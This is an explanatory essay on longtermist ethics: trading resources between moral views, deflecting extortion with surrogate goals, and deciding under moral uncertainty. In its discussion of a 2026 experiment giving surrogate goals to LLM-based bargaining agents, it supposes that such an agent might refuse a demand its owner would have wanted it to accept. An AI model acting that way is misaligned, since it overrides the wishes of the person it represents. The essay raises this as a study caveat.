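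The remaining case also has a problem, which Forethought calls scale tipping. Suppose a million galaxies of misery and a million galaxies of happiness exactly cancel out. Under joint summing, adding one pleasant society around one star could turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one. It is hard to believe that such a small change could matter so much.

Separate summing avoids this but is extremely sensitive to bads. If the solar future is halfway to the upper bound, and bads count the same as goods, then one star system's worth of misery anywhere in 20 billion galaxies subtracts half of the maximum value. A defender also has to say whether a painful hour in a happy life counts as a bad, or only a life that is miserable overall.

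If people could prevent all executed threats, Forethought thinks only linear views would fail to reach a mostly great future through trade. It concludes that preventing executed threats is worth a great deal of effort, even if it requires considerable sacrifice.

### Deflecting threats

Bob could announce that he will never give in. If Alice believes him before she commits to the threat, she has no reason to make it, but if she has already committed, the animals suffer. Extortionists might also punish people who adopt this policy, to discourage others from adopting it.

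That risk is one reason why the researcher Tobias Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, suggests a defence that leaves extortionists no worse off. He imagines a woman who wants money but cares even more about staying alive, and who expects someone to threaten to kill her unless she hands over her money. She gives herself a surrogate goal, which is an intense new desire to prevent the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. An extortionist can now threaten to make the sphere rather than to kill her. She might still pay, because she would hate the sphere to exist. But if she refuses and he carries out the threat, the result is a useless lump of platinum rather than her death.

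The surrogate goal has to be separate from the original one. If she chose "prevent murder", a single death threat would target both. Threatening to make the sphere must also be about as attractive to extortionists as threatening her life. If it is less attractive, they will go on threatening to kill her, and if it is much more attractive, she will face more extortion than before. Her relatives complicate this, because a threat to her life also puts pressure on them, whereas a threat to make the sphere puts pressure only on her.

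The extortionist must also believe that she cares about the sphere. People usually judge what others want by what they do, but Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that a good surrogate goal should hardly affect what she does. If she takes care to stay alive and shows no interest in platinum, extortionists have good reason to threaten her life instead. She could prove that she is sincere by spending money on preventing spheres, but then the surrogate goal would cost her money.

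Baumann thinks the idea is more realistic for AI systems than for people, because people can't easily choose their desires, while developers might be able to make an AI system's goals visible to everyone. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried the idea on agents built from language models. In their example, an agent represents a business, and a rival threatens either to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the business or to burn $100. The agent should respond to both threats the same way.

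Across 101 scenarios, two methods worked much better than explaining the idea to the model. One was to train the model further on suitable examples. The other used three separate prompts that had the model detect a threat to burn money, translate it into the ordinary kind of threat, and respond to the translation. The three-prompt method also had the fewest side effects on the model's other behaviour.

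The experiment is evidence that developers can make an agent treat the two threats alike. But extortionists might not switch to the harmless one because, as Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge, they have no reason to prefer either threat against such an agent. Developers could make the agent slightly less willing to give in to ordinary threats. But if the extortionist ignored the surrogate goal anyway, the agent might then refuse a demand that its owner would have wanted it to accept.

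Even a perfect surrogate goal prevents only the harm from threats that are carried out. Alice could still take most of Bob's resources by threatening to burn money, so he would also need some other protection.

The law already provides some protection against threats. Threatening a violent crime is often a crime itself, and courts may set aside a contract that someone signed under duress. But the law doesn't forbid every threat to destroy something of value. If Alice may lawfully keep animals in terrible conditions, her threat to keep more of them can look like a business plan that she is willing to change for a fee. Forethought suspects that it may be very difficult to distinguish such threats from ordinary offers objectively. It also doubts that all parties would accept and obey a law against them, and those who expect to profit from extortion have a reason not to.

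### Few parties and majority bans

Trade can protect a moral view only if someone who holds it has something to trade. Suppose one person in a thousand holds the correct moral view, and the people with power are a random sample of humanity. If ten people share all the power, there is a 1% chance that at least one of them holds the correct view. With a thousand people the chance is 63%, and with ten thousand it is almost 100%.

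*Stratified Utopia* suggests that people who want to maximise total wellbeing, or have other exotic values, are overrepresented among the rich and influential. But the way people acquire power may also favour the wrong values. Forethought warns that if the first to reach a galaxy can keep it, a few people who are especially willing and able to grab resources may end up with nearly all of them. Giving everyone alive an equal share would avoid this, but if trade were restricted, many galaxies would go to people with no use for them.

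Even when power is widely shared, a minority can lose what it values most. Most rich countries make it a crime to distribute psychedelic drugs. Forethought observes that most people don't value these drugs highly, while a minority values them greatly, and that they are arguably not very harmful to society. A future majority might similarly ban hedonium because it seemed unnatural.

Majority rule counts votes without regard to how much each voter cares. Suppose 900 people would each lose 1 unit of value if hedonium were legal, and 100 people would each gain 50. Legalisation would produce a total gain of 5,000 and a total loss of 900, but a ban would win by nine votes to one. The minority could pay the majority to lift the ban and still gain overall, if the law allowed such payments. This deal would be harder to reach if people supported the ban mainly to show loyalty to their own side.

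Taking away the majority's power to ban things would also rule out some useful bans. A ban on breeding animals to torment them would protect Bob from Alice, and it might pass only because most voters found the practice disgusting. A constitution would have to allow such bans while protecting harmless things that only a minority values, and people who disagree about which beings can suffer will also disagree about what is harmless.

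### Agreements that have to outlast the people who made them

L gives up her distant units when she signs the bargain, but S has to leave L's home alone for as long as anyone cares about it. Forethought expects much of the bargaining to happen before people have settled space widely, so the parties would be exchanging claims to galaxies that nobody had reached. S's remote successors may be the ones who decide whether to respect L's home, and they would have made no promise to her and would already have the galaxies she gave up.

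L could transfer her claims in stages, so that S's successors have something to lose by breaking the agreement, but after the last stage she would have nothing left to withhold. *Stratified Utopia* suggests that constitutions might make the division hard to reverse, or that an AI in control of the resources could commit itself to keeping the agreement. Either safeguard would have to keep working even if what the parties want changes. If S's successors come to care about the home unit, or L's successors about the galaxies, they will have a reason to seize what their predecessors gave away.

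An unbreakable agreement also has a drawback. Suppose S promises to fill his galaxies with one kind of blissful mind, and his successors discover that another kind is far happier. They would still have to create the first kind unless the agreement allowed changes with the other side's consent.

### Bargaining before or after people are rich

Suppose Hana and S have 1,000 units to divide. Hana needs 5 units for food, medicine and a home, and each of those units is worth 400 to her. She would use any further units for enormous works of art, and each of those units is worth 1 to her. S values every unit at 1. They use Nash's rule, which picks the division that makes the product of their gains largest.

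If they bargain while Hana is poor, and each gets nothing without a deal, she receives 5 units, worth 2,000 to her, and S receives 995. A sixth unit would raise her gain by only 0.05% while lowering S's by 0.1%, so under the rule it goes to S.

Now suppose they wait until economic growth has given Hana her 5 units, which she will keep whatever happens. They then bargain over only the other 995, each of which is worth 1 to either of them. Nash's rule divides these equally, so S gets 497.5 units instead of 995.

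Hana's tastes are the same in both cases. She is easily satisfied in the first because the deal gives her what she wants most, which she already has in the second. Waiting makes her harder to satisfy, as Forethought predicts, but she gains from it, ending up with a value of 2,497.5 instead of 2,000. She would accept the early deal only if she urgently needed those 5 units or doubted that growth would provide them, so S would be getting the galaxies for so little because she was poor.

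People who bargain early also know less about their own values. Forethought notes that because none of us yet knows what we would want after reflection, we might accept a process we would reject if we knew. For instance, before reflecting, Nora and her brother might agree that whichever view proves more common should decide what happens to most of the galaxies. Once Nora knows that hers is the rarer view, she has a reason to refuse.

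### Better enforcement and cheaper bargaining

Forethought expects superintelligent machines to remove some of the obstacles that prevent trade today. They could make contracts impossible to break, so Victoria wouldn't have to trust Paul to give up meat. Each person could also have many artificial delegates with plenty of time to look for deals that benefit both sides. The cost of arranging a trade would usually be tiny compared with the gains.

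The same enforcement could also help extortionists. Alice's main difficulty was convincing Bob that she would hurt the animals even after he refused, and an unbreakable commitment would solve that. Her delegates could also search for whatever frightens him most. Better enforcement therefore helps only if people can be stopped from committing to carry out threats. It may also arrive too late for bargains made before people become rich, since the machines that make them rich may be the same ones that can enforce contracts for millions of years.

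Some people will turn down trades that would improve the world by their own standards. Forethought gives the example of someone who believes that paying to offset carbon emissions does good, but that buying the right to pollute is wrong. Cheaper contracts wouldn't change that person's mind.

The parties can also fail to agree even when every promise is binding. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, illustrate this with the game of Chicken, where two players each dare or swerve. If both dare, each gets −9. If both swerve, each gets 3. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. Tossing a coin to decide who dares would give each player 3 on average. But if each expects the other to swerve, each expects to get 5 by daring without an agreement, so both will reject the coin toss.

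One remedy is to let the parties renegotiate when bargaining fails. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) considers players who act through computer programs that can renegotiate. Under mild assumptions about their beliefs, the players do at least as well with programs that guarantee each of them the payoff from their own worst efficient deal. That guarantee may be worth nothing to the hedonist or the lover of wisdom, because the worst efficient deal for each gives every unit to the other.

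Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose that the players commit to a new game with the same structure but better results. In their example, one player can also concede, which gives the other 8 and the conceder nothing. Nobody would normally choose this, but the players can agree to use it and share the 8 units. They then choose "dare" or "swerve" on paper, and the agreement determines what each receives. If one dares and the other swerves, the one who dares still gets 5, but the other gets 3 instead of 1. If both swerve, each gets 4. If both dare, a lottery sometimes lets them both swerve instead, so the average result is −2 rather than −9.

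Neither player has to say who would have won the original game, because every result is at least as good for both as the one it replaces. Surrogate goals work similarly, leaving the bargaining unchanged while making its worst outcome less harmful. But both players are guaranteed to do at least as well only if they choose as they would have in the original game. If two players who would both have swerved decide to dare because a crash is now less harmful, each gets −2 instead of 3.

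## Acting when unsure which standard is right

Someone who finds merit in all four standards still has to decide what to do. Suppose Clara has a million dollars to give away and is considering three funds. The home trust protects the people, language and countryside she loves. The hedonium fund aims to convert every reachable galaxy into hedonium as soon as possible. The options fund tries to prevent irreversible decisions about the galaxies until people have had time to think and bargain.

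Clara has 35% credence that she should judge futures by her own limited values, 25% by her idealised values, and 20% each by trade and ultimate value. She also thinks that if anything is ultimately valuable, it is pleasure, and twice as much pleasure is twice as good. The table gives invented scores for each fund by each standard. Each row has its own scale, from 0 for the worst fund to 1 for the best.

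| Standard | Credence | Home trust | Options fund | Hedonium fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own limited values | 35% | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Idealised values | 25% | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Trade | 20% | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Ultimate value | 20% | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

### Four methods

The simplest method is to follow the most credible standard, so Clara would give everything to the home trust. But the result depends on how she counts standards. Idealised values and trade both favour the options fund, and if she regarded them as two versions of one standard, that standard would have 45% of her credence and she would give everything to the fund instead. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, give a more extreme case. Someone has 10% credence in egoism and 90% in utilitarianism, divided equally among ten versions of it. Each version has only 9%, so under this method she should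 do what egoism recommends, even if all ten versions of utilitarianism forbid it.

The second method is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, where choiceworthiness is how strongly a standard favours an action. For each fund, Clara would multiply its choiceworthiness under each standard by her credence in that standard, then add up the results. To do this she needs a common unit. Suppose the gap between the best and worst funds is one unit by three of the standards, but a million units by ultimate value, because so many galaxies are at stake. The hedonium fund then scores 200,000, the options fund just over 160,000 and the home trust less than 1. By this method, Clara should choose the hedonium fund, although 80% of her credence is in standards that rank it last.

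If she kept her credences in the other three standards in proportion, her credence in ultimate value would have to fall to about four in a million before this method favoured the options fund. Linear values tend to determine the result because the amount at stake under them grows with the number of galaxies, while limited values soon reach a ceiling. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism, and the realist's wager is an extreme example of it.

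The third method treats the standards as parties to a bargain. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025), each theory receives a share of the money in proportion to its credence. Without a deal, Clara would give $350,000 to the home trust, $450,000 to the options fund and $200,000 to the hedonium fund. This split scores 0.35 + 0.45 × 0.7 = 0.665 by her limited values and 0.56 by ultimate value. Giving everything to the options fund would score 0.7 by her limited values and 0.8 by ultimate value, and the other two standards would gain as well. But her limited values would gain the least, so Nash's rule, which maximises the product of the gains, gives about $35,000 to the home trust and the remaining $965,000 to the options fund.

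These amounts depend on details that are hard to justify. If Clara counted idealised values and trade as one party, the home trust would get about $61,000. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) avoid this by raising each theory's gain to the power of its credence, so that dividing a theory into identical copies doesn't change the result. They also consider several defaults and find none clearly best. If the default were the worst score in each row, their version would give the whole million to the options fund.

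The fourth method is a moral parliament, which Bostrom first suggested. Clara imagines a hundred delegates, with 35 for her limited values, 25 for idealised values and 20 for each of the other two standards. Newberry and Ord propose that the delegates negotiate as if a lottery would decide, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. This gives even a large majority a reason to make concessions. But the option with the most votes actually wins, so Clara never has to act on an option that only a few delegates support. If the delegates vote on whole funds, they should all agree on the options fund, because it is better by every standard than the lottery they would otherwise expect.

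Negotiation can also lead to an option that few delegates would have chosen first. In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, 30% that pigs matter but clams don't, 10% that clams matter too, and 20% that eating pork is always forbidden. The theory she has most credence in recommends the pork pie, and the linguine is the dish most likely to be permissible. But most delegates strongly oppose the pie, some strongly oppose the linguine, and none strongly oppose the curry, so the parliament would probably choose it.

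### Comparing units across standards

Clara assumed that a million times as much is at stake under ultimate value as under the other standards. If she instead uses the table's scores unscaled, the options fund scores highest at 0.855, followed by the home trust at 0.575 and the hedonium fund at 0.2. Where her money goes therefore depends on the choice of units.

A gambler can measure every outcome in dollars, but someone unsure which moral standard is right may have no common unit. Kaczmarek and colleagues quote the philosopher Edward Gracely, who held that each moral system has its own way of viewing reality and that these "cannot be directly compared". In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Ord defend maximising expected choiceworthiness and argue that different theories may share a universal scale. This is plausible for two utilitarians who disagree only about whether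 animals count, since they can use human pleasure as the unit. It is much less plausible for Clara, because loving the countryside doesn't commit her to a view about how many blissful minds it is worth.

Another reply is to give each theory an equal say by stretching or shrinking its scores until they have the same spread. But then an option that nobody wants can change the result. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Abdullah is unsure whether only humans matter or all sentient creatures do. He has to choose between grant applications with these scores:

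| Application | All creatures matter | Only humans matter |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease that affects people and some animals | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals to study migraine | −50 | 0 |

Suppose Abdullah finds the two views equally likely and rescales each to run from 0 to 1. With only the first three applications, eradicating the disease wins by 1.4 to 1. Adding the rat experiment stretches the first view's scale so much that the other applications score almost the same on it. The cash grant then wins by about 1.86 to 1.83, although nobody would fund the experiment. Abdullah can avoid this if, when setting the scales, he ignores any option that another option beats on both views.

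Bargaining needs no common unit. If Clara multiplied every score for ultimate value by a million, Nash's rule would still divide her money the same way. But this also means that a theory can't get more influence over a choice just because the choice matters more under that theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate this problem with the example of Jenny, who has equal credence in total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a million dollars to reducing the risk of extinction or to homeless people. The decision about the money matters much more under utilitarianism, while the decision about killing matters much more under common-sense morality.

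If Jenny bargains over each choice separately, she tosses a coin for each, and in the example her expected score is 0 on both theories. If she bargains over both together, she refuses to kill and gives the money to reducing extinction risk, which scores 9 on both theories. To be sure of finding such deals, she would have to bargain over every decision in her life at once, which nobody can do. A parliament has the same difficulty. Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that following one's favourite theory can also lead to a series of choices that is worse, according to every theory, than the opposite choices, and that the same problem affects several other methods that avoid comparing units.

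Many people who are unsure between two charities want to divide their money. Nash's bargaining rule can support this, but under that rule a suitably weighted coin toss for the whole sum is just as good, which few of those people would accept. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer some version of maximising expected choiceworthiness, while Kaczmarek and colleagues prefer bargaining. The case for bargaining is strongest when, as with Clara's four standards, there is no natural common unit and one standard would otherwise determine every choice.

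Clara can also test how much the units matter. If she maximises expected choiceworthiness, the hedonium fund beats the options fund only if ultimate value has more than about 17 times as much at stake as each of the other standards. The home trust wins only if her limited values have more than about 3.7 times as much at stake as each of the others. Someone who measures the stakes in galaxies will easily get a ratio above 17, so the test won't persuade a committed hedonist, but Clara will learn which assumption she would have to defend.

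### The argument from stakes

Clara might also wonder whether to seek power. If only a narrow range of futures is any good by her values, and other people won't come to share those values, then how good the future is by those values depends almost entirely on who controls the galaxies. In their essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill respond with three scenarios, all of which assume good conditions for reflection.

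In the first scenario, beings who start with different preferences almost never converge on an accurate moral view and act on it. In the second, humans generally converge, but aliens and AIs don't converge with them. In the third, a fairly high fraction of humans, aliens and AIs converge.

Many people believe in the second scenario, but Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt it. If the best futures are a very narrow target, humans' shared preferences are too vague to lead everyone to it. Something about the world would have to lead people there, such as much stronger arguments for the correct view, or experiences that reveal their own goodness. But these should also influence aliens and AIs. This reasoning works if the target is narrow. If human values are easier to satisfy, people could agree closely enough through their shared biology and still have little in common with aliens. Aliens might also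 be unable to have the experiences that persuade humans.

Moorhouse and MacAskill then compare the first and third scenarios. Suppose there is almost no convergence and Clara has a billionth of all power. The future is on track to have a hundred-millionth of the value it would have for her if she had all the power. This is more than her share of power because she might influence a major decision or benefit from trade. If she spends her life seeking power and multiplies her share by a hundred, the future will be worth a millionth of that maximum, so she will have gained about one part in a million.

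Now suppose that convergence is broad, that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and that a surviving future is worth 10% of the best one. Raising the chance of survival by one part in a hundred thousand adds

0.00001 × 0.10 = 0.000001

or one part in a million. Making a surviving future better by a millionth of the best future's value adds almost as much. Moorhouse and MacAskill think a person who devotes her life to either task can do better than this. If so, the best work in the third scenario achieves more than seeking power does in the first, and Clara should act mainly as if convergence will be broad.

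### Testing the premises

If twenty thousand people each reduced the risk to survival by one part in a hundred thousand, they would remove the entire 20% risk. An individual reduction of that size seems optimistic for an ordinary career, though less so for someone with unusual skills in a neglected field. But expecting to multiply one's power by a hundred is also optimistic. If ten million people with Clara's share all did so, they would have all the power there is, so most people who try must fail.

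Clara must also consider how likely each scenario is. If she has 90% credence in the first and 9% in the third, work that pays off only under broad convergence must do ten times as much good there to match the expected gain from seeking power. Someone who could raise the chance of survival by one part in ten thousand could still do that much good.

The argument doesn't apply to people who are already very powerful, as MacAskill acknowledges in a footnote. Someone who doubled their power from a thousandth of the total might gain about a thousandth of the maximum, a thousand times as much as Clara would. Their pursuit of power could also do others the most harm.

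A deeper difficulty is that the two gains are fractions of different things. In the first scenario, Clara gains a millionth of what the future would be worth to her if she controlled everything. In the third, she gains a millionth of the value of the best future, judged by a standard that many kinds of beings would share. To compare these gains, she has to know how much she cares about each maximum, so she again faces the problem of comparing units.

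MacAskill thinks that after reflection he would be much more likely to care about value on a cosmic scale if convergence were broad, and that without convergence his values would probably be closer to today's common sense. He therefore cares less about what happens without convergence, but he and Moorhouse call this reason much more debatable than their first one. Someone else might want as many galaxies as possible whether or not anyone agreed with her. If she cared a hundred times as much about getting them as about the best future under broad convergence, a millionth of what she wanted would be worth a ten-thousandth of that future to her. Her work under broad convergence would then have to be a hundred times more effective to compete than if she valued the two equally.

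This doesn't show that MacAskill is wrong to care more about one scenario. A person who wants to promote whatever is truly good has more to aim at if there is something that many minds would recognise as good. A person with limited values has a different reason not to seek power, because a small, secure share already gives her nearly everything she wants. The argument for seeking power is therefore strongest for people who have linear values, expect nobody to share them, and expect to gain little from trade.

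### What each standard recommends

Preventing human extinction is usually good by all four standards, but how much it matters depends on the standard. MacAskill thinks that if humans died out and most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not build a new civilisation. Even if none did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe at around 50%. If both chances were 50%, the chance that the region stayed empty would be 25%. Someone who thinks the replacements would be as good as humanity should therefore value preventing extinction at about a quarter of what she otherwise would.

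A believer in ultimate value who expects broad convergence should apply most of this discount, since the replacements would have a fair chance of discovering what is good. Ruth has little reason to apply it, because no alien civilisation would include her children's descendants or speak her language. Nora's idealised values might also favour a human future over an alien one, but if other humans would end up disagreeing with her too, their survival is worth less by her values. By the standard of trade, extinction is bad for nearly every human party, and whoever came afterwards would have no need to bargain with them.

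The standards give less support to spreading one's own values. Future people may be able to design their successors' preferences or fix their own, and MacAskill gives the example of a religious zealot who makes himself permanently certain of his faith. A realist should fear fixing values permanently because her present view may be false, and someone who trusts idealised values should fear it because her present values may not survive reflection. Both have more reason to encourage other people to think carefully than to spread their present views. Ruth needs neighbours who will respect her home, but a partner in a distant galaxy is more useful to her if he wants different things. Rivals with linear values have a reason to recruit supporters, but if they all do so, their efforts may largely cancel out, so they would do better to agree to stop.

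Ultimate value and idealised values both strongly support keeping options open, and there may not be much time to do so. MacAskill expects the variance in how good the future might be to fall by about a third this century, mostly because of events other than extinction or AI takeover. For example, a dominant power might build an AI system to enforce its constitution forever. But keeping every option open would not suit Ruth, who wants a guarantee that nobody will ever destroy her home. Trade also depends on agreements that people can't easily undo.

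People can satisfy most of these demands at once by permanently protecting a small share of resources for those with limited values and leaving the use of the distant galaxies undecided. As with L and S, people with linear values would give up very little.

Several standards also support preventing threats and stopping a small group from taking all the power. A ruler might hold a false moral view, stop reflecting too early, seize Ruth's home or refuse to trade. Preventing extreme suffering has broad support too, although Ruth's attachments don't require it unless she also accepts duties to strangers. MacAskill estimates that bads such as suffering deserve about 4 to 10 times as much weight as goods, but he still suspects that making good futures better is usually a higher priority. This is partly because he expects people to miss opportunities for good more often than they create bads, and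 because the risk of vast suffering is hard to reduce.
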